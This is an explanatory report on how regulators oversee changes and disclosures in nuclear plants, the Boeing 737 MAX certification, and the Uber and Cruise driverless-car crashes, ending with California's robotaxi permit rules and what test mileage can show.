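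Inspections are the main check, but they cover few of the operator's decisions. At the national average, San Onofre's two reactors would have produced about 2,850 screenings in the three years between inspections. The 2009 team examined 15 changes that Edison had screened out, or about one screening in 190. Even if those 15 had been a random sample and all correct, up to 18% of such decisions could still have been wrong, at 95% confidence. Inspectors do better than chance because they pick the changes that seem riskiest. But in 2009 they picked the steam generators and still missed the weaknesses in Edison's package, so a larger sample would not have helped unless they also had more time and expertise.

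An operator with a vague safety report has fewer changes to submit for approval. San Onofre's report did not describe how engineers had modelled the flow in the original generators. An NRC inspector concluded that Edison could not have departed from a method that the report never mentioned, even though Mitsubishi's error was in the flow model. Edison sent the NRC six updates to the report over ten years, and the NRC documented only two reviews of them.

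An operator may also redesign a change so that it no longer needs approval. Some members of the public suspected Edison of doing this. Dapas and colleagues saw no safety concern, because a change that meets the criteria adds no more than a minimal risk. But that reasoning holds only if the operator applies the criteria correctly, which the critics doubted.

The former regional head suggested always requiring an amendment for changes to major parts of the reactor's cooling system, instead of letting the operator decide. A fixed list is easier to enforce than "more than minimal", and it would add few amendments for steam generators, since only about 12 more reactors were likely to replace theirs. But it would also require amendments for many harmless changes. The former director of reactor regulation pointed out that the other replacements under 50.59 had caused the NRC no trouble. A list would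 be harder to write for software, because a few altered lines can matter more than a new component. Rules on material changes to robots face the same difficulty.

The NRC has not adopted such a list. The eCFR text, current to 9 July 2026, shows no amendment to 50.59 since 30 December 2024. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) describes an alternative test, released in June 2026, for new plants whose licences rely more on calculated accident probabilities. The eight criteria may not readily apply to these plants, so their operators would need exemptions to use the test. On 1 July the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor licensing rules, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The agency's chairman told Power Magazine he expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026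 or early in 2027.

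## The Boeing 737 MAX: approval delegated to the manufacturer

At San Onofre, the operator decided whether a change needed the regulator's approval. In American aviation, a manufacturer's employees may grant approval on the FAA's behalf. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX this way. The aircraft was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

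In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS for a narrow set of conditions, then widened that set during flight testing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined how the FAA certified MCAS. The FAA set up the review with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and the FAA's own members on it had not worked on the MAX. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote a second report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the House report draws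 heavily on Boeing's internal records, and the international reviewers reached similar conclusions about how little the FAA understood of MCAS.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegates approval through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company forms a unit of its own employees, who examine designs and test results and can determine on the agency's behalf that the designs comply with the rules.

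The FAA chooses which approvals to keep. Its Boeing oversight office makes those decisions itself and audits the unit's work on the rest. Early in the MAX programme, the office let the unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that it met the rules, and it later delegated more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not find this to be a common practice at the FAA. The office at first kept the approval of the safety documents on MCAS, but then delegated that too. Boeing therefore developed MCAS and assessed its safety, and its employees also held much of the FAA's power of approval. The FAA itself issued the aircraft's certificate in March 2017.

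### From fast turns to slow flight

The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. In tightening turns at high speed, it might not have met an FAA handling requirement. The MCAS software corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface at the tail, which changed the force that pilots felt on the control column. MCAS acted without the crew's approval and did not notify them, so it belongs near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Pilots could still counter it with their electric trim switches.

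Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, including when the aircraft was not under the extra load of a tight turn. Its engineers added low-speed values to a software table and let MCAS move the stabiliser farther at those speeds, because a control surface has to move farther in slow air to have the same effect. In March 2016 the programme's general manager and its chief project engineer approved the redesign. The chairman of the international review described the result as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

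Every version of MCAS before the crashes used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. These sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Relying on one sensor became more dangerous once MCAS could act at low speed, because an aircraft that has just taken off is slow and has little height in which to recover.

Boeing did not update its safety assessment when it extended the software to low speeds. The assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds needed no new assessment, in effect judging that the expansion was not a material change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis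 of any version after Revision C.

### The assumptions behind the approval

Boeing relied on pilots to correct any false activation, and assumed that they would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so four seconds allowed:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to manage that. If they took ten seconds to respond, the stabilizer could move up to 2.7 degrees, unless something stopped it first. The four-second response time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the international reviewers found no studies to support it. Boeing also had contrary evidence from 2012, when one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

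The assumption also led Boeing to conclude that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. If the crew didn't, the movements would add up.

Boeing's failure calculation included a further allowance. Some MCAS failures counted as hazardous, and their probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the system failing by 1 in 1,000, to reflect how seldom the aircraft would be flying in certain parts of its envelope:

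10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The system could therefore fail a thousand times as often as the limit and still pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a non-standard approach and thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights.

The rules for modified aircraft also had a gap. A manufacturer that changes an approved design must assess the parts it changes and the parts affected by the change. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not cover them even though they affected MCAS. The reviewers proposed extending the rule to unchanged parts that affect the changed ones. The same gap would arise if a robot's maker connected an old, approved camera to new steering software. FAA guidance on when a change is substantial enough to need a new certificate also focused on large structural alterations and did not treat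 software changes as substantial.

### What the FAA was told

The table sets events at Boeing beside what the FAA knew of them, as the two inquiries describe them.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | The House committee found no evidence that any of the four delegated employees who knew of the result reported it |
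| 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system; a delegated employee agrees | Early briefings describe a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions |
| 2015–2016 | A delegated employee asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of one sensor; one also raises concerns about repeated activation | The employee does not pass on the concerns raised in 2016 |
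| March 2016 | Managers approve the low-speed redesign | Hours later, officials who do not know of the redesign agree to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual |
| March 2017 | The safety assessment still covers only the high-speed version | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

The speed trim system was an older function that, like MCAS, moved the stabiliser automatically. Boeing presented MCAS as part of this system because, according to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, calling MCAS new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Training was expensive for airlines, and Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training.

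Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to regulators by name and described it as new. The international reviewers partly support this, since they found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But a regulator can know that a function exists without knowing the conditions under which it now operates, which is also a problem in approving driverless cars. Boeing did not update its certification plans to say that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. It spread the description of MCAS across several documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

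The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have demanded a separate analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. It thought this analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the smaller surface that pilots move with the control column. This judgement came after two crashes, but it is more specific than the hindsight about San Onofre because it identifies an existing FAA procedure and the hazard that procedure was likely to reveal.

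### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly installed, refurbished angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the cutout switches.

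The next day another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it and faced several other warnings. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to remind crews how to deal with a stabiliser that moves by itself, but the order did not mention MCAS.

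On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Boeing relied on a quick and correct response by the crew as the main protection against a single failed sensor, but left the system out of the pilots' manual. Some critics blamed the airlines' maintenance and the pilots' training. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the crew who survived on 28 October showed that pilots could stop the stabiliser, although they had the help of a third pilot. Both captains who died had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

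### Pressure on delegated staff

FAA rules require that delegated employees work free of undue pressure from the rest of the company. In November 2016, a few months before the MAX was certified, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of these employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which obtained the survey from a whistleblower, said that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

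These figures describe only the perceptions of the people who responded. They don't show that anyone approved a particular document under pressure. The 29% is still worrying, because the FAA depends on these employees to report problems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found separate signs of pressure and noted that the FAA had already required corrective action based on its own interviews. The review also found that Boeing's procedures kept problems inside the company. An employee with a difficulty had to try to resolve it within the unit before involving the FAA's experts, and had to give the unit a summary of any direct conversation with them.

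The four delegated employees who knew of the slow simulator response may not have broken any rule by not telling the FAA. The House committee acknowledged that some of the failures to pass on information that it documented did not violate FAA regulations or guidance. Pressure on the employees was therefore only part of the problem, since the rules did not clearly require anyone to tell the FAA some of the most important facts.

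FAA staff also reported pressure. In a draft internal survey from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much. The committee described FAA managers overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. If the FAA had kept approval in-house, the people making the decision would not have been Boeing employees, but commercial interests could still have influenced them.

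### Could the FAA do without delegation?

The usual defence of delegation is that the FAA lacks the people and knowledge to replace it, and staffing figures support this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior, and the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. Replacing the unit person for person would mean enlarging the office more than thirtyfold, and many of the experienced recruits would probably have to come from Boeing. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons. The review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved.

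This is a good reason not to abolish delegation, but it doesn't explain why the FAA gave up the MCAS documents. The agency could have delegated routine work and kept the work on new functions that move a flight control by themselves. That would still take more staff, because even 5% of the unit's work would occupy about 75 people at its level of staffing, more than the whole office had. But the FAA could question Boeing's assumptions about a function without repeating all of Boeing's work on it.

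The argument for delegating to manufacturers because they have more expertise is partly circular. The reviewers thought the agency's engineers may have lacked the insight to judge MCAS because they had so little involvement with it. When a regulator delegates hard questions, its staff get fewer chances to learn how to answer them, and their inexperience then becomes a reason to delegate more.

Delegation also gave the job of review to people who knew the design well enough to see its weaknesses. A delegated Boeing employee asked about the single sensor nearly three years before the first crash, and the concerns raised in 2016 about repeated activation also proved correct. An FAA engineer working from outdated documents might have missed both problems. But nobody outside the company had to hear the questions or decide whether Boeing had answered them. The reviewers recommended that the FAA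 be more directly involved in safety-critical work, and that delegated employees be able to talk directly to the agency's experts without fear of reprisal.

The FAA brought in an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

### The 2020 law and the return of authority

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve individual members of a manufacturer's delegated unit, protects their direct communication with the agency, and prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work. Manufacturers of airliners must disclose systems that can move flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates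 findings on critical design features.

These provisions closely match the MCAS failures. A duty to disclose would have covered the simulator result more clearly than the old rules did, and a check on the four-second assumption would have given the FAA a reason to ask for that result. But the FAA still depends on the manufacturer to update its description of a system when the design changes, and Boeing had considered the low-speed extension of MCAS less critical than the original function.

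The FAA has since returned a different authority to Boeing, which is to issue airworthiness certificates. Every new aircraft needs one at the end of production to confirm that the individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. It renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years in May 2025. From 29 September 2025 Boeing could again certify some aircraft of both types, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026). Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks.

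On 17 July, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. The agency said eight months of data had shown comparable production quality whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificates. It will continue its inspections and audits, and plans to use the time it saves to look for problems earlier in production.

Having FAA and Boeing inspectors work alternate weeks was a better test than a record of trouble-free work, because both groups saw similar aircraft from the same factories over the same months. But the FAA's announcement gave no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how small a difference the comparison could have detected. Boeing's inspectors also knew the FAA would compare their results with its own, and they may be less careful once it stops.

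The comparison is also weak evidence of how Boeing's delegated engineers would handle another change like the one to MCAS, because an inspector at the end of the production line checks an aircraft against its approved design. In 2018 the approved design included an MCAS that relied on one sensor, and an aircraft built to that design would have passed inspection.

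## Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco: approval of driverless testing

Uber needed nobody's approval to test self-driving cars in Arizona, whereas Boeing had needed the FAA's approval for the 737 MAX, even if Boeing's own employees gave much of it. In March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. Five years later Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was carrying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars under permits from two state agencies. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a woman and dragged her about 20 feet. The agencies had the power to stop Cruise, but they relied on the company to tell them what its car had done.

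### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own sensors and driving software. The software did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped beforehand, while an employee in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop. The pedestrian, Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table uses data from the car, which federal accident investigators published in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

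| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Either standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
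| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a preset goal for that type of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along it. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

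Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay in braking. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the speed of the impact.

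A rough calculation shows how much harder braking might have helped. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph), about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s², its speed on impact would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph

But the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit in place, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the delay.

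The Volvo's own emergency braking system turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Federal standards did not require emergency braking, so Uber could disable it without approval.

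### From two people in the car to one

With both braking systems restricted or off, avoiding a crash depended almost entirely on the person in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down towards it. She looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the last bend. It named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak management of risk, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

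Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made the recording easier. It called this an operational decision that allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Uber therefore expanded its testing while reducing the supervision of each car. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including Cruise, used two people in their test cars.

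Uber was the developer, the operator and in effect the authoriser, and almost nobody filled the role of assessor. Its self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations also handled those duties, but had no experience in safety management. Uber had a technical or practical reason for turning off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, for delaying its own system's braking and for removing the second operator. But each choice made the car more dependent on the remaining operator, and nobody was responsible for considering their combined effect.

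The operator's attention was also likely to fade as the software improved. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and notice its failures less often when failures are rare. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber could have checked on its operators through cameras inside the cars, but it seldom did unless someone reported a problem. Over about ten months, it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them.

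Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times by then, and its records since September 2016 list no earlier collision with a pedestrian. By the rule of three, even 50,000 laps without such a collision would show only that the rate was below about one in 17,000 laps. The record also combined laps with two people in the car and laps with one, so it was weaker evidence about the safety of having one person in the car, as Uber did by March 2018. A count of collisions also excludes software failures when an alert operator brakes in time.

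### No application to refuse

In 2015, Arizona's governor issued an executive order that let companies test self-driving cars on public roads without applying for permission. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that they met a few basic conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements. Uber didn't have to send a statement because it had a person in every car.

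The order thus treated the person in the seat as a sufficient safeguard and did not address whether that person could stay attentive or whether the company was checking that they did. Uber stopped testing in all its cities the day after the crash. A week later the governor suspended its testing in Arizona, which the state had permitted without examining whether it should.

At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles, invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety but did not require or approve them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019, when 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments. The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application, including a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts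 review it before issuing a permit.

It is hard to know whether such a review would have saved Herzberg. Pennsylvania introduced one in July 2018, partly because of her death. Under its guidance, a company that tests above 25 mph must have a second person in the car or give a lone operator enhanced training. Uber's cars in Tempe drove at up to 45 mph, so regulators applying that rule would have had reason to ask about staffing and training. Pennsylvania also required more information from all six of its first applicants before approving any of them.

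Uber could still have shown a reviewer a phone ban, a drug-testing policy, cameras facing the operators and at least three weeks of training. But it had never tested this operator for drugs, even after the crash, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of her driving. An authoriser would have had to inspect the operation as well as read the application to find these gaps.

### What Uber changed

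Uber carried out its own review and commissioned an outside one. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay and let braking build up four times as fast.

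The new software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber reported that in a simulation of the Tempe crash, this software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in that crash, so the simulation cannot show how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

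Uber also created an internal assessor, a safety department separate from the teams that developed and tested the cars, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. Arizona had not changed its rules for cars with a person inside by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019, so other developers could still test there as Uber had.

### San Francisco's objections to the Cruise permit

California did require permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether a company could run driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether it could carry paying passengers. At first, Cruise could charge fares only in part of San Francisco and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145*. In December 2022, Cruise asked the CPUC to loosen these limits.

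On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge fares at any hour. Both companies could already carry passengers in the city around the clock for free, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) notes. The vote still mattered because fares give a company a reason to run many more cars, and San Francisco (2023) objected that the CPUC had set no limit on the area, the hours or the size of the fleet.

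The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, also complained that the CPUC's draft decision relied only on Cruise having submitted a passenger safety plan that was complete and seemed reasonable. The CPUC had adopted that standard before any driverless cars were operating in San Francisco. By August 2023 it had evidence of driverless cars driving over fire hoses and getting in the way of emergency crews, but it added no conditions to address this. Six days after the vote, the city asked the CPUC to put the decision on hold.

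The CPUC, an outside body, had made the decision, but Cruise could largely meet its requirements with Cruise's own documents. The CPUC could still modify, suspend or revoke the permission, but to use that power well, it would need to know when something had gone wrong.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

Less than two months after the vote, a woman stepped into a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco against a red signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath it.

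According to Cruise, the car mistook a frontal collision for a side impact. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle but dangerous when a person is under the car. The car could have driven up to 100 feet or a whole block in search of a safe place, but it stopped when it detected interference with a tyre.

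Most of what is known about the company's response comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director posted on an internal channel that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials.

That afternoon, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should take its fleet off the road until they could fix the problem. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a suspension. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", and Cruise counted it as the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That record is relevant to how often its cars hit people, but it is almost no evidence of what they do afterwards, because Cruise had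 only one such case and the car had failed in it.

The operator decided on its own to keep running the cars. The DMV could have overruled the operator, but only if it knew there was a decision to make.

### What Cruise told officials

Cruise had a 45-second video from the car's cameras that showed the dragging. Its staff planned to play the video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves. The table compares what each audience saw and heard.

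| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, over a poor connection | Nothing |
| NHTSA | Full video, with interruptions; a copy within hours | Nothing at the first meeting |
| DMV | Disputed: Cruise staff remember playing the full video, but the DMV said it saw only part | Nothing at the first meeting |
| CPUC | No video; Cruise said the CPUC had declined to watch it | Not the full details, according to the CPUC |
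| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, without connection problems | Discussed it fully |
| Journalists | A clip that left out the dragging | Nothing; Cruise told some that the car had stopped immediately |

Before the meeting on 3 October, NHTSA wrote to Cruise asking how the car had moved after the impact and whether the company could have known that someone was trapped underneath. In a preparatory meeting, Cruise staff identified the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly" and drafted an answer in case officials raised it. At the meeting with NHTSA, they described the crash in general terms and did not mention that the car had dragged the person. They played the video from an employee's home computer, where it kept freezing or going blank.

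Cruise deliberately didn't tell journalists about the dragging. News reports had blamed its car for the whole collision without mentioning the Nissan, and senior staff concentrated on correcting them. Once they knew about the dragging, they discussed amending the company's public statement but decided against it, partly to avoid another round of coverage. Cruise continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact. Forbes revealed the dragging on 6 October, after hearing about it from a member of the city's Board of Supervisors.

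### The suspension and the investigation

On 24 October, three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. It said that Cruise had not disclosed the car's movement after the collision and had shown only part of the video, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Cruise showed the full video to city agencies and sent NHTSA a copy the same day, which supports this finding. Its decision to prepare an answer about the dragging and then wait for someone to ask is harder to excuse.

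The report was also not an independent assessment. Cruise paid for it, as Welch (2024) notes in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*. The firm did not interview the regulators, and it could not establish which video the DMV had seen. It left the assessment of the cars' safety to engineers, including a consulting firm that examined the technical cause of the crash. The firm still criticized its client, calling the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

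Luu, who published a summary of the report, thought the behaviour it condemned was normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. That may explain the behaviour, but it also gives regulators a reason to be careful, because a company used to deciding for itself what to disclose may keep doing so after it gets a permit.

Cruise accepted that it had "failed to live up to the justifiable expectations of regulators", as IoT World Today reported, and confirmed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating. Its co-founders and nine other leaders left, and it cut 24% of its workforce, according to CBT News. The company later paid penalties to the CPUC and NHTSA. It also admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department to giving NHTSA a false report of the crash. General Motors eventually stopped funding the robotaxi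 programme.

### Checking the operator's facts

Arizona could have acted on Uber's decision to remove the second person only if it had required the company to report the change. California did require approval, but the agencies knew little more about the crash than Cruise chose to tell them. A stricter test for the August permit might have limited the number of cars, but it would not have revealed what one of those cars had done in October.

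The threat of suspension did not solve this problem and may have made it worse. An operator that expects to lose its permit over a bad crash has a reason to say as little as possible about it. The threat encourages openness only if the operator expects the authoriser to find out anyway, and to punish concealment more severely than the crash. Other companies may have learned from Cruise's experience to expect both.

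The DMV found out because another public body had better information. Involving several agencies is often slow, and here it meant that Cruise gave at least five briefings of varying quality. But it also meant that a frozen video in one meeting did not keep the facts from everyone. An authoriser could rely less on luck by requiring, within a day of every serious crash, the complete recording and a written account of everything the car did until its final stop.

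Investigators of the Tempe crash could check what the operator and Uber told them against other records. The operator told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her phone had been in her purse. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and the streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive. The investigators also compared Uber's record of the car's speed and movements with data from Volvo's recorders, and the two agreed. They could make this comparison because Uber had built its system into a Volvo. When one company makes both the car and the software, investigators may have only that company's records.

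## Robotaxi permits in California, Nevada, Texas and Britain

California's DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles two and a half years after it suspended Cruise. Its announcement of 28 April, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), calls them the most comprehensive in the country. A company still needs the CPUC's permission as well to run robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Nevada and Texas require less evidence beforehand, while Britain is introducing separate approvals for how a car drives and for who runs it.

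### Three steps to deployment in California

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* prohibits autonomous driving on public roads unless the state's rules permit it. A developer in California must go through three stages, each with its own permit. Arizona, by contrast, allowed testing without an application in 2018.

| Stage | At the wheel | Test miles needed first, light vehicles | Test miles needed first, heavy vehicles |
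|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trained driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Deployment | Nobody | Another 50,000, driverless | Another 500,000, driverless |

California previously barred driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, so the last column mainly concerns trucks. At each stage, their developers may drive up to 400,000 of the required miles in other states. The law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that no other state requires a set number of test miles.

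The developer must also describe its safety case, which has to cover cybersecurity, day-to-day operation, the risks of machine learning, the failure of parts, and what happens when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. Uber's software in Tempe had an inadequate design, since nobody had programmed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

California's DMV asks developers to explain how the evidence supports the safety case, but doesn't ask for all the evidence, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* says could be "highly technical and voluminous". This keeps the review manageable, but reviewers then depend on the developer's summary, as the FAA did with MCAS. The DMV's reviewers can request more information and consult outside experts.

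The DMV can approve a deployment only if it is satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington points out that the rules do not define the term. The DMV therefore has a lot of discretion, with only limited guidance from the mileage requirement.

### What 50,000 miles can show

If a car completes 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about one per 16,700 miles. At that rate, an average American motorist, who drives roughly 13,500 miles a year, would have such a failure about every fifteen months. American drivers have a police-reported crash about one-thirtieth as often, or once every 500,000 miles. The table shows how likely cars with different crash rates would be to cover 50,000 miles without a crash.

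| True crash rate | Chance of 50,000 miles without a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 miles, about the human rate | 90% |
| Three times the human rate | 74% |
| Ten times the human rate | 37% |
| 1 in 5,000 miles, a hundred times the human rate | Less than 0.01% |

A car that crashes ten times as often as human drivers would thus have a better than one-in-three chance of covering the distance without a crash, but a car with a fault that causes a crash every few thousand miles would almost certainly crash along the way. The distance screens for gross defects, much like the 50,000 engine-hours that European regulators wanted from the Boeing 777.

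The DMV sets a minimum number of miles, which need not be crash-free, and then examines what happened during them, including hard braking and cars that became stuck. These events are more common than crashes, so 50,000 miles can provide enough of them to study. The driverless miles are the more informative half, because a safety driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused.

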